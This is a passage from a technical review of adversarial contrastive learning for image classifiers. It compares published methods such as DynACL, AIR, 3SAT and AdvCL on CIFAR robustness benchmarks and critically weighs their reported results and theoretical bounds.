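| ResNet-20 | Both, with selected pairs | 75.5% | 53.7% | 42.0% |

On the two larger networks, the contrastive term alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 and 1.7 points and standard accuracy by more than two points. It made the ResNet-20 less robust. The ResNet-20's drop in accuracy under AutoAttack was measured on only 1,000 images, but its accuracy under PGD, measured on all 10,000, also fell, by 1.6 points.

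When the loss already included the consistency term, the contrastive term added 0.27 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.66 on the WideResNet. It added 2.0 on the ResNet-20, again measured on 1,000 images. Raising the weight of the consistency term from 2 to 3 on the ResNet-20, without any contrastive loss, gave 42.3% robust accuracy and 73.3% standard accuracy. Compared with that result, using the contrastive term gave about two points more standard accuracy at similar robustness. These figures come without a measure of variation between training runs, and such variation could easily account for the smallest differences.

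The contrastive term adds little computation because it reuses the adversarial examples that the classifier trains on. By the same count used for RoCL, ten attack steps and an update on the perturbed copy take eleven passes per image. Including the clean image in the update makes twelve, about 9% more, so the methods being compared use nearly the same amount of computation.

It is less clear that the gain comes from contrasting classes. When Bui and colleagues tested the contrastive term alone on the two larger networks, they left out cross-entropy on clean images. The contrastive term was then the only part of the loss that used clean images, which may explain some of the gain in standard accuracy. A better control would give the baseline the same clean images through another loss. The consistency term comes close to this. Under AutoAttack, it recovered 0.58 of the 1.50 points gained on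 the ResNet-18 and 0.75 of the 1.68 gained on the WideResNet.

AutoAttack is a suitable test for ASCL because the contrastive loss is used only in training, leaving an ordinary classifier with no obvious extra component for an adapted attack to target. On all 10,000 test images, the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.80%, slightly below the 53.08% for TRADES, but its standard accuracy was higher, at 87.70% against 84.92%. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, a supervised defence from the same year, was marginally better on both measures, with 88.22% standard accuracy and 52.86% under AutoAttack. The contrastive term is therefore one way to improve the trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy, but other methods did equally well without it.

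Bui and colleagues attribute the benefit to a lower ratio of the average distance within a class to the average distance between classes. Adversarial training alone makes each class more compact but moves the classes closer together. In their ResNet-20 tests, the ratio fell from 0.64 with adversarial training to 0.49 with ASCL, while robust accuracy rose. This does not show that the lower ratio caused the improvement, because the contrastive loss is designed to lower it and ASCL also included the consistency term. The network with the contrastive term alone was less robust, which suggests that compact, well-separated classes are not sufficient.

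### Representations before and after robust training

A contrastive term adds little if supervised adversarial training already produces much the same representation as contrastive training. Ghofrani and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare layers of ResNet-50 networks trained with label-free contrastive learning, supervised contrastive learning or ordinary cross-entropy. CKA measures how similar one layer's representations are for each pair of images in a set, then compares these similarities with those from another layer. The score is near 1 when the two sets of similarities closely match.

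Without adversarial training, the three networks had similar early layers but very different later ones. Attacks also changed each network's representations greatly, most of all near the output. After adversarial training, clean and perturbed inputs had much more similar representations, and the three networks also became much more alike. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that robust training leads toward a "universal set" of representations, whatever the training loss.

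The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because adversarial training also made different layers of the same network more alike. If a network's layers all arrange images in similar ways, a layer of another network that matches one of them will match many of them. High CKA scores could partly reflect this loss of specialisation.

The comparison is more informative about when labels help. With a frozen encoder, the label-free network's clean and perturbed representations diverged in its middle layers, and it was less robust than the other two networks. After adversarial full fine-tuning, they diverged less, and the network had the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy under 20-step PGD of the three on both CIFAR datasets. The supervised contrastive network, which had already used the labels during pretraining, hardly changed with full fine-tuning.

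Label-free pretraining followed by labelled fine-tuning therefore did better than using labels throughout. The supervised contrastive network also went through both stages, so extra training alone does not explain why the label-free network beat it. Extra training may explain some of the label-free network's lead over the cross-entropy network, since Ghofrani and colleagues did not match the total computation. In their AutoAttack tests, which they ran only on CIFAR-100, the label-free network also benefited greatly from full fine-tuning.

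### Two recent uses of the loss

*C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) returns to pairs that need no class labels. It makes two perturbed copies of each image, one with PGD and one with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The original image is the anchor, each copy is a positive, and different images are negatives. The loss averages two InfoNCE terms, one for each copy. The method then uses labels to train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder.

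On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, close to 8/255, Ghosh and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Undefended network | C-LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 18.47% | 55.28% |
| PGD | 15.59% | 68.67% |
| CW | 16.40% | 59.85% |

These figures look too good, most likely because PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. PGD repeats the kind of step that FGSM takes once, so it should fool the network at least as often, yet accuracy is 13 points higher under PGD. Raising the perturbation budget to 0.08, about 20/255, still leaves 57.56% accuracy under PGD, whereas the supervised networks in the tests of dual batch normalisation kept less than 24% under AutoAttack at 16/255.

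Ghosh and colleagues used neither AutoAttack nor an attack adapted to the defence. Their main baseline is an undefended network, and their comparison with other defences includes networks with different architectures. The method did worst on a ResNet-18, reaching 31.27% under PGD. Training with C-LEAD changed how the networks respond to these three attacks, but the results do not establish that it makes them more robust than supervised adversarial training does.

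In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the supervised loss for dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class so that a new network can learn from those alone. Their method, C²R, shapes the synthetic images to make a network trained on them more robust.

C²R's contrastive robustness loss takes the same form as Khosla and colleagues' loss. An anchor's positives are its perturbed copy and the clean and perturbed images of its class, and its negatives come from other classes. To find hard negatives with little computation, C²R stores earlier representations by class and retrieves those most similar to the anchor. The full loss is (1 − η) times the classification loss plus η times the contrastive loss, with η at 0.4 or 0.6. The contrastive term replaces an earlier approach that only matched each class's average clean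 and perturbed representations. C²R also orders training examples so that those closest to being misclassified come first.

With ten synthetic images per class on CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss alone raised average robust accuracy from 24.81% to 26.04%. The ordering alone raised it to 26.73%, and both together raised it to 28.41%. These averages are for a perturbation budget of only 2/255. They appear to leave out AutoAttack, since the full method scored 18.95% under it at that budget, about ten points lower than under PGD.

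With ten images per class, C²R's lead over other distillation methods also depended on the attack's strength. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, C²R reached 18.95% accuracy, against 18.51% for D⁴M, which generates its images with a diffusion model. At 4/255, C²R fell to 2.31%, below D⁴M's 5.07%. At the usual budget of 8/255, C²R's accuracy under PGD was 0.88%. The gain from its contrastive loss therefore applies to small synthetic datasets under weak attacks. Li and colleagues compare C²R only with other distillation methods, so their results give no evidence of an advantage over adversarial training on the full data.

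## Why does strong augmentation weaken robustness, and what can be done?

Supervised training can leave images almost unaltered because class labels show which ones belong together. Label-free contrastive learning must learn the groups from augmented views, which requires strong augmentation. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* that this augmentation is the main reason label-free methods were less robust than supervised adversarial training.

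The experiments used ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear classifier. ACL, the best of the earlier label-free methods tested, reached 37.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, while supervised adversarial training reached 46.23%. Without adversarial training, label-free and supervised networks differ by less than one point in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. The larger gap therefore seemed to come from combining contrastive learning with adversarial training.

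### How strong augmentation groups a class

InfoNCE can group photographs of the same class without labels when their crops look alike. For example, tight crops from a close-up photograph of a frog and from one taken further away may both contain little more than green skin and an eye. An encoder will tend to give such similar crops similar vectors. Training also pulls each crop's vector towards those of other views of the same photograph, so the vectors for the two photographs end up near each other as well. Enough overlaps of this kind can link most of the photographs in a class.

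Luo and colleagues take this account from earlier theoretical work. It helps explain why Wang and Liu credited strong augmentation with grouping images that the loss alone would leave scattered. When augmentation is weak, views of different photographs rarely overlap, and ordinary contrastive learning becomes much less accurate.

### What it costs in robustness

Supervised adversarial training usually applies mild augmentation, which shifts the image slightly and sometimes mirrors it. ACL and RoCL use SimCLR's much stronger augmentation, which includes tight crops, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. Luo and colleagues identify two ways this harms robustness.

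One reason is a mismatch between training and testing. The encoder learns to resist attacks on heavily altered images but is tested with attacks on unaltered ones. The researchers measured this mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of data through the similarities between their members. The gap between augmented training images and original test images was about six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with supervised augmentation. They calculated this from raw pixels, and a measure of perceptual similarity showed the same trend.

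They also prove an upper bound on the test loss that rises with the distance between the augmented and original data. A higher bound does not necessarily mean a higher loss, so the theorem makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

Strong augmentation can also make classes inseparable. If two images from different classes differ by no more than 16/255 in any pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can turn both into the same image, halfway between them, and no classifier can then be right about both. Under supervised augmentation, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is more than 16/255 apart, but under contrastive augmentation the smallest distance falls almost to zero. This is probably because some photographs contain areas of pure black or white, and a crop of such an area looks the same whether the photograph shows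 a cat or a bird.

This measurement does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers drew 50 augmented versions of every training image and looked only for the smallest distance. A single pair of black crops can reduce that distance to zero. The mismatch with the test images affects all the training data, so it seems the more likely cause of a gap of several points. Strong augmentation also made supervised adversarial training perform worse, which suggests the harm does not depend on the contrastive loss.

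### No fixed strength closes the gap

If strong augmentation helps the representation and harms robustness, a medium strength might be a good compromise. To test this, Luo and colleagues defined a single strength s, from 0 to 1, that scales every augmentation except mirroring:

| Augmentation | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest crop, as a share of the image | 10% | 55% | 100% |
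| Chance of a colour change | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Largest change in brightness, contrast or saturation | 40% | 20% | None |
| Chance of conversion to greyscale | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Contrastive methods normally use an augmentation strength of s = 1. Lowering it to 0.5 raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79%, about half the gap to supervised adversarial training, which reached 46.23%. However, weaker augmentation lowered standard accuracy, and no fixed strength closed the rest of the gap.

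This test is the clearest evidence for the dilemma because it varies the strength of augmentation within one method. However, the dilemma explains only part of the gap, since half of it remains at the best compromise.

### DynACL's schedule

An encoder does not need strong augmentation and weak augmentation at the same time. Luo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Adversarial Contrastive Learning (DynACL), starts with strong augmentation, while the encoder is learning to group images, and weakens it step by step. For training that lasts T epochs, the strength in epoch t is

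$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so the strength stays constant for K epochs and then drops by K/T. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, it drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs.

DynACL also shifts the weight from ACL's clean loss to its adversarial loss:

$$L(t) = \left(1-w(t)\right)L_{\mathrm{clean}} + \left(1+w(t)\right)L_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad w(t) = \lambda\left(1-s(t)\right)$$

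L_clean and L_adv are the clean-pair and perturbed-pair losses of ACL's dual stream. The constant λ, set to 2/3, controls how far the weights move. Counting epochs from 0, the schedule gives these values:

| Epoch | Strength s | Shift w | Weight of the clean loss | Weight of the adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 999 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.63 |

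Training therefore begins as ordinary ACL. The adversarial loss counts twice as much as the clean loss halfway through, and about 4.5 times as much by the end. In the last 50 epochs, every crop keeps at least 95.5% of the image and colours change only 4% of the time, so the network trains on attacks against nearly unaltered images. The researchers say the schedule ends at a strength of 0 and weights of 1/3 and 5/3, but the formula would reach those values only in epoch 1,000, just after training stops.

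Continuing to lower the augmentation strength until the end of pretraining seems to help slightly. Holding it at 0.3 from epoch 700 onwards gave 45.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 46.46% for the full schedule. The step length K hardly mattered, with results between 45.77% and 46.46% for values from 1 to 100. These results come from models that went through an extra training stage after DynACL's pretraining.

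### Training on clusters

The extra stage turns DynACL into DynACL++. Contrastive training teaches the encoder to tell images apart, whereas the final classifier has to tell classes apart. DynACL++ narrows this difference by inventing labels:

1. Sort the training images into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors, using the encoder's clean normalisation set.
2. Treat each image's cluster as its label, and train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder for 10 epochs, using its adversarial normalisation set.
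3. Train the whole network on the same invented labels for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss.

None of these steps uses true labels. The clusters come from the clean set because it represents clean images more accurately.

Luo and colleagues tested the changing schedule and the cluster stage separately and together. All four results are for CIFAR-10 with a standard linear classifier:

| Method | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack |
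|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32% | 40.44% | 37.62% |
| ACL with the cluster stage | 77.40% | 45.48% | 43.24% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 48.40% | 45.04% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 49.21% | 46.46% |

Under AutoAttack, the cluster stage adds 5.62 points to ACL but only 1.42 to DynACL, so the cluster stage and DynACL seem to correct some of the same loss of robustness. A short stage of supervised-style training can recover much of that loss even when the long contrastive stage used strong augmentation throughout.

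DynACL++ scores 0.23 points above the supervised baseline under AutoAttack, or 23 test images, and about 4.5 points below it in standard accuracy.

#### How much comes from augmentation?

Comparing ACL with DynACL does not isolate the effect of augmentation, because DynACL also changes the loss weights and borrows two techniques from BYOL: a slowly updated copy of the encoder and the stop-gradient operation. The borrowed techniques do not explain the gain in robustness, since DynACL still reached 44.92% under AutoAttack without them. The encoder copy mainly raised standard accuracy, from 75.00% to 77.41%.

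The loss weights matter more. With the cluster stage included and the two losses kept equal (λ = 0), weakening the augmentation gave 44.81%, which is 1.57 points above ACL with the same cluster stage. Changing the loss weights as well added another 1.65 points. The changing augmentation therefore accounts for only about half of DynACL's advantage when both methods include the cluster stage. Luo and colleagues do not report the same split without the cluster stage, where the augmentation may contribute more.

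DeACL had already avoided the dilemma in a different way, by using strong augmentation only in the teacher's training, which involves no attacks. Its 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack is almost the same as DynACL's 45.04%, though the figures come from different papers. In both methods, the network learns to group images before it trains on attacks against mildly altered ones.

### Can strong augmentation help?

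In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, Ruize Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) dispute the conclusion that strong augmentation has to harm robustness. They start from DeACL, whose teacher has learned from strongly augmented images, while its student is trained only on mildly changed ones. The student may therefore fail to learn how the teacher handles more varied images.

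Their method, DAQ-SDP, gives the student clean and perturbed versions of both mildly and strongly augmented images. Each of these four streams has its own batch-normalisation parameters, and the student is trained to match the teacher's representation in all of them. After training, the researchers keep only the batch-normalisation parameters for mildly augmented, perturbed images. In the later epochs, the method also perturbs the student's weights in the direction that increases its loss, to train it to tolerate small changes to both its weights and the images.

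On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, adding the strongly augmented images raised accuracy under PGD from 30.68% to 32.11% and standard accuracy from 51.44% to 52.67%. With one shared set of normalisation parameters, accuracy under PGD still rose to 31.56%. The full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.31% to 23.42%, but the researchers tested its separate parts only with PGD, so the contribution of augmentation under AutoAttack is unknown.

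The benefit also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the size that Luo and colleagues used, DAQ-SDP had 45.12% accuracy under AutoAttack and DeACL had 45.31%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ruize Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller network lacks the capacity to fit the extra images. As evidence, they report that adding one strongly augmented view lowered a ResNet-18's standard accuracy on its CIFAR-100 training images from 54.45% to 52.78%.

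These results are compatible with the dilemma. ACL strongly augments every attacked image, whereas DAQ-SDP always includes mildly augmented ones and has a teacher that provides a target for how the network should represent each altered image. Strong augmentation seems to hurt when strongly augmented images replace those that resemble the test images, but it can help a large enough network when they are added instead.

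### Making the match independent of augmentation

Adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) keeps the augmentation but tries to limit its influence on the representation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, derive it from a causal argument about how images arise. Each image has a content, such as a frog, and a style, such as the colouring or framing. Content and style are independent, and only the content determines the class. Augmentation changes only the style, so the probability of the right answer should be the same whichever augmentation the trainer applies.

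Because the true classes are unknown during pretraining, Xu and colleagues treat each image as its own class. They write the probability of the label given the image as the product of two probabilities, that of the perturbed copy given the image and that of the label given the copy. They require this product to stay the same under any two augmentations.

To turn this into a loss, they replace both probabilities with similarities. Let x be an original image, x^u its view under augmentation u, and a^u the perturbed copy of that view. With sim comparing the network's outputs for two images, each image in the batch gets the score

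$$p_u(x) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,a^u)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_k,\,a_k^u)/\tau}} \cdot \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a^u,\,x^u)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(a_k^u,\,x_k^u)/\tau}}$$

The first fraction measures how well the perturbed copy matches the original, and the second how well it matches its own clean view. Unlike InfoNCE, the sums never compare one photograph with another. They add up each image's match with its own copy, so an image's score depends on how well it matches relative to the rest of the batch. The AIR penalty compares the scores under two augmentations:

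$$L_{\mathrm{AIR}} = \sum_{x} p_1(x)\,\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}$$

A version of the penalty without attacks, which Xu and colleagues take from earlier work, compares the original only with its clean views and so has one fraction. For example, a batch might contain a frog and a ship, with the temperature set to 0.5 as in ICLR Blogposts' sample code. If the frog has similarity 0.9 to its view under one augmentation and the ship has 0.5, their scores are 0.69 and 0.31. If another augmentation swaps the similarities, the scores swap too and the penalty is 0.30. If both similarities are 0.5 under both augmentations, the penalty is zero. The full method adds the penalties with and without attacks to the contrastive loss, each with a weight of 0.5.

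The loss does not strictly follow from the causal argument that motivates it. The usual rule for probabilities sums over all the perturbed copies an image could have, but the argument uses only one. If the attack always produced the same copy from an image, the probability of that copy would be 1, not a similarity between two vectors. The assumption about style is also doubtful for strong augmentation, because a crop that shows only black background removes the frog and so changes the content too.

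#### A small gain over DynACL

When Xu and colleagues added AIR to DynACL, CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.05% to 45.17% with a standard linear classifier and from 50.52% to 50.60% after adversarial full fine-tuning. Gains this small could be due to chance. Each figure is the median of three fine-tuning runs on the same pretrained encoder, so the reported error margins of 0.04 to 0.08 points don't include variation between pretraining runs.

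The method's gains were larger in other settings. With a standard linear classifier, it added 1.14 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 1.17 on STL-10, and it added 1.50 points to ACL on CIFAR-10.

AIR's gain in standard accuracy depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues report an increase on CIFAR-10 from 75.39% to 78.08%. They measured the 75.39% themselves on DynACL's published weights, but Luo and colleagues had reported 77.41% for those weights. Against that figure, AIR adds only 0.67 points.

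Weakening the augmentation may also make a model less accurate on images with common corruptions such as noise or blur. In the same experiments, DynACL with a standard linear classifier was 73.92% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with the mildest corruptions, compared with 76.57% for ACL. The difference nearly disappeared for the most severe corruptions (62.51% against 62.78%), and on CIFAR-100 DynACL did slightly better than ACL on mild ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that DynACL's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 arises because weak augmentation late in training fits the encoder too closely to the original images. AIR raised DynACL's accuracy on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 76.62%.

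### 3SAT attacks the original images

DynACL uses images close to the original photographs only at the end of training. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2025) attacks the original photographs throughout training and uses augmented views only in the part of the loss that learns the representation.

3SAT builds on BYOL, so it has no negatives. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Make two augmented views of every image and calculate BYOL's loss between them.
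2. Run five steps of PGD on the unaugmented image to move its output away from the output for the clean original.
3. Calculate the same kind of loss between the original and its perturbed copy.
4. Add the two losses, with a gradually increasing weight on the adversarial one, and update the network.

With x′ and x″ for the two augmented views, δ for the perturbation and d for the squared distance between normalised outputs, the loss is

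$$L = d(x', x'') + a(t)\,d(x, x+\delta), \qquad a(t) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{t-W}{T-W}\right)$$

W is the number of warm-up epochs, during which the network trains without attacks. On CIFAR-10, W is 0 and T is 1,000, so the adversarial weight is 0 at the start, 0.5 at epoch 500 and almost 1 at the end. On CIFAR-100, W is 200, so the weight reaches 0.5 at epoch 600.

The weight must increase gradually, because training with a constant weight collapsed. An original and its perturbed copy look almost identical, so an untrained encoder can match them without learning anything useful. RoCL had already lost robustness with a similar pairing. In 3SAT, as in DeACL, the encoder first learns to match different crops and is only then pushed hard to resist attacks.

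The warm-up mattered most on CIFAR-100, the dataset with more classes. Extending it from 0 to 200 epochs raised standard accuracy from 51.06% to 57.89% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.96% to 28.04%. A warm-up of 800 epochs gave the highest standard accuracy, 60.68%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 27.14%.

Fang and colleagues also dropped dual batch normalisation. When they restored it, accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.42% with the adversarial normalisation set, compared with 49.73% for the version with a single set. But they do not compare original and augmented images under otherwise equal conditions. When they attacked augmented views instead of original images, training failed. ACL trains successfully on attacked augmented views, so the failure may reflect 3SAT's design more than a general effect of augmentation.

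### Are 3SAT's results credible?

These are the reported CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, beside those of DynACL with AIR, the strongest earlier label-free method in the comparison. Standard accuracy comes first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

| Protocol | DynACL with AIR | 3SAT | Robust gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear | 78.08% / 45.17% | 89.14% / 49.73% | 4.56 |
| Adversarial linear | 77.42% / 46.01% | 88.23% / 54.81% | 8.80 |
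| Adversarial full | 82.14% / 50.60% | 93.55% / 66.79% | 16.19 |

The frozen-encoder result is high but not far from that of Ruize Zhang and colleagues, who reached 49.07% under AutoAttack with a BYOL teacher and a larger ResNet-34, though with 85.91% standard accuracy. Fang and colleagues' gain on STL-10 was also modest, at 0.54 points of robust accuracy with a standard linear classifier.

The result after full fine-tuning is much harder to believe. 3SAT would beat the paper's supervised reference by 11.25 percentage points in robust accuracy and about nine in standard accuracy. That reference, the leading ResNet-18 on the RobustBench leaderboard according to Fang and colleagues, has 55.54% robust and 84.59% standard accuracy.

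In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10's labels and extra unlabelled images reached about 53% robust and 82% standard accuracy. Even with the extra images, its robust accuracy was almost 14 points below 3SAT's. A larger network does not explain the difference either, since the much bigger WideResNet-34-10 reached about 53% under AutoAttack with TRADES or ASCL.

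3SAT's standard accuracy of 93.55% is as surprising as its robust accuracy of 66.79%. Kim and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18, which had no robustness, was 92.82% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. 3SAT's results would mean that a network of the same type can become this robust without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images.

3SAT's lead also more than triples under full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning tends to reduce differences between pretraining methods, as it did with DeACL's lead over ACL.

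This suggests that the fine-tuning or the test may differ from those used for the earlier methods. Fang and colleagues' figures for those methods match the published ones, which indicates that they copied the results rather than rerunning all the methods with their own fine-tuning code. They also do not state the perturbation budget for the AutoAttack test. The comparison assumes 8/255, and a smaller budget would give higher figures. Neither point shows that the result is wrong.

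The paper also contains some errors. It gives RoCL's accuracy under AutoAttack with adversarial linear fine-tuning as 8.72%, but Luo and colleagues report 29.69%. The lower number is RoCL's result on CIFAR-100 with a standard linear classifier, so it was probably copied by mistake. The paper also reports a 7.06-point gain in standard accuracy, but its own figures give 6.56. These errors do not affect the main result, but they are a reason to check it.

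Fang and colleagues link to a public code repository, which should make their results easier to check. A useful test would be to run their fine-tuning code on a DynACL encoder and on a network with random weights. If those also exceeded 60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, the gain would come from the fine-tuning rather than from 3SAT's pretraining. No independent replication appears to exist as of October 2026, so the claim that 3SAT is more robust than the best supervised ResNet-18 remains unconfirmed.

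## Does robustness learned on single images carry over to classes and new tasks?

Label-free pretraining teaches an encoder to recognise a particular photograph after an attack. A classifier has to recognise what the photograph shows, and its classes may not have appeared in the encoder's training data. A short derivation gives the conditions needed for robustness on single images to carry over to classification.

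### When a stable representation gives a safe decision

Let h be the encoder's representation of a clean image whose correct class is y. A linear classifier gives each class k the score w_k·h + b_k and picks the class with the highest score. The margin of the correct class over a rival k is the difference between their scores:

$$m_k = (w_y - w_k)^{\top}h + b_y - b_k$$

Suppose that no allowed perturbation moves the representation by more than r. The attacked image then has the representation h + d, where d is no longer than r, and the margin changes by (w_y − w_k)·d. The worst case is a d of length r that points directly against w_y − w_k, which lowers the margin by r‖w_y − w_k‖. The decision is therefore safe if, for every rival k,

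$$m_k > r\,\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert$$

Dividing the margin by ‖w_y − w_k‖ gives the distance from h to the boundary between classes y and k. The condition therefore means that a representation is safe if it lies farther than r from every boundary of its class.

Contrastive losses measure similarity by cosine, and for two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. If the attacked and clean representations always have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, the distance r between them is at most 0.2. The difference between two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 has length about 1.4, so the classifier needs a margin above 0.28, a fifth of the largest such a classifier could have without the constants b. If the cosine falls to 0.9, r rises to 0.45 and the margin must exceed 0.63.

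This argument holds only if r is at least as large as the movement caused by the worst perturbation, and adversarial contrastive learning does not guarantee that. A training attack finds only some perturbations, so the largest movement it causes is a lower bound on r. If PGD moves a representation by 0.2 but a better attack can move it by 0.3, the classifier needs a margin of 0.42.

The loss also acts on the projection head's output, whereas the classifier uses h. If an attack changes h without changing the head's output, the loss stays low even if h crosses a class boundary. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on vector length. A cosine of 0.98 allows h to move by 0.2 if its length is 1, but by 2 if its length is 10.

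Finally, the loss does not guarantee a margin between classes. An encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly stable, with an r of zero, but has no margin. InfoNCE prevents this collapse by training the encoder to tell images apart, but that does not ensure that a boundary can separate frogs from ships. Luo and colleagues added the cluster stage to DynACL++ to help the encoder tell classes apart too.

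### A guarantee, and its price

A formal result closes part of this gap by making strong assumptions. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove that a low contrastive loss under attack implies a low classification loss under attack. They extend an earlier analysis of ordinary contrastive learning and assume the following:

- Every image belongs to a hidden class. An anchor x and its positive x⁺ are two images drawn independently from the same class.
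- The negative x⁻ comes from a class drawn at random, which may be the anchor's own.
- The attacker perturbs only the anchor, and finds the worst perturbation within the budget.
- The loss is a convex function ℓ of f(x̃)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)), where f is the encoder and x̃ the perturbed anchor.

The later task is to tell two different classes apart with a linear classifier. In its simplest form, with one negative per anchor, the result is

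$$R_{\mathrm{class}} \le \frac{1}{1-q}\left(R_{\mathrm{con}} - q\,\ell(0) + G_M\right)$$

R_class is the classification loss under attack, averaged over random pairs of classes, and R_con is the contrastive loss under attack. q is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and G_M accounts for having only M training examples. The inequality holds with high probability over the choice of those examples.

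The proof uses a simple classifier whose weight vector for each class is that class's average representation. Its score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one is f(x̃)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)), averaged over positives and negatives. For a convex loss, the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses, so the classification loss can exceed the contrastive loss only because of false negatives, which are negatives drawn from the anchor's own class. For these, the average difference is zero and the expected loss is at least ℓ(0), whatever the encoder. The bound subtracts this unavoidable part and rescales the rest.

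With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1. For Zou and Liu's example losses, hinge and logistic, ℓ(0) is 1 and the loss on a wrong answer is at least 1. If the contrastive loss under attack is 0.4 and G_M is negligible, the classification loss is at most 0.33. In an average two-class task, the classifier therefore misclassifies at most a third of the images under attack, compared with half for guessing.

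G_M is rarely negligible, however. It depends on Rademacher complexity, which *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) describes as a classic measure of the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. Roughly, it measures how well a family of networks can fit random labels. For fully connected networks with d layers and P weights, Zou and Liu obtain an allowance that grows in proportion to

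$$K\sqrt{\frac{d\,P}{M}}$$

where K increases with the attack budget and with the product of the limits on the layers' weights. Take a network with five layers and a million weights, trained on 50,000 triples of anchor, positive and negative. The square root is 10. K must be at least 2, because a smaller value would not let the network bring the hinge loss down to zero. Leaving aside a constant that the formula does not specify, the allowance is at least 20, while a wrong answer can cost as little as 1. The bound is then true but says nothing useful. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take 40,000 times as many triples, or two billion.

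The assumption about positives matters even more. The theorem pairs two different photographs of the same class, whereas RoCL and ACL pair two views of one photograph. The theorem therefore assumes we already know which images share a class, and discovering this is the hardest part of label-free learning. The result describes supervised contrastive learning better than the label-free kind. It also leaves out augmentation and the projection head, and it requires the later task to use the same hidden classes as the pretraining.

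Zou and Liu extend the result to several negatives, and show that averaging the representations of several positives and several negatives gives a tighter bound. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small three-layer network, larger groups improved robust accuracy, as did a penalty on the size of the weights, which the bound also motivates. Under PGD with a budget of about 5/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 46.71% to 48.17%. At half that budget, a small penalty raised it from 67.67% to 69.25%, but the largest one gave no gain. Weight penalties often help networks generalise, so these results are weak evidence for the theorem.

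### AdvCL: preparing the encoder for classes

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) treat the same gap as a practical problem. They argue that networks easily lose robustness when the task changes from matching views of an image to naming classes, even if all the images come from one dataset. They cite earlier methods' reliance on adversarial fine-tuning as evidence. In their CIFAR-10 tests, RoCL's robust accuracy under PGD was 39.54% with a standard linear classifier and 43.11% with an adversarially trained one.

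"Forget" is not quite the right word for this case, because a frozen encoder cannot lose anything during linear fine-tuning. The missing part is more likely the margin. Their method, AdvCL, tries to supply it during pretraining. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Make two strongly augmented views of every photograph.
2. Perturb the original, unaugmented photograph to raise the contrastive loss, and use the result as a third view.
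3. Filter the original so that only its fine detail remains, and use that as a fourth view.
4. Update the encoder to draw the four views together and push other images away, while also training it on adversarial examples to predict which cluster each photograph belongs to.

#### The high-frequency view

The filter in the third step uses a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry edges and texture. AdvCL deletes all waves below a set frequency and rebuilds the image from the rest. For a CIFAR photograph, this removes about a fifth of the waves but most of the shading, leaving something like an outline drawing.

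Fan and colleagues chose this view because earlier work had found that networks rely on fine detail to classify clean images accurately and that attackers mostly alter this detail. Adding the view slightly improved both robust accuracy under PGD, from 50.19% to 50.45%, and standard accuracy, from 80.17% to 80.85%.

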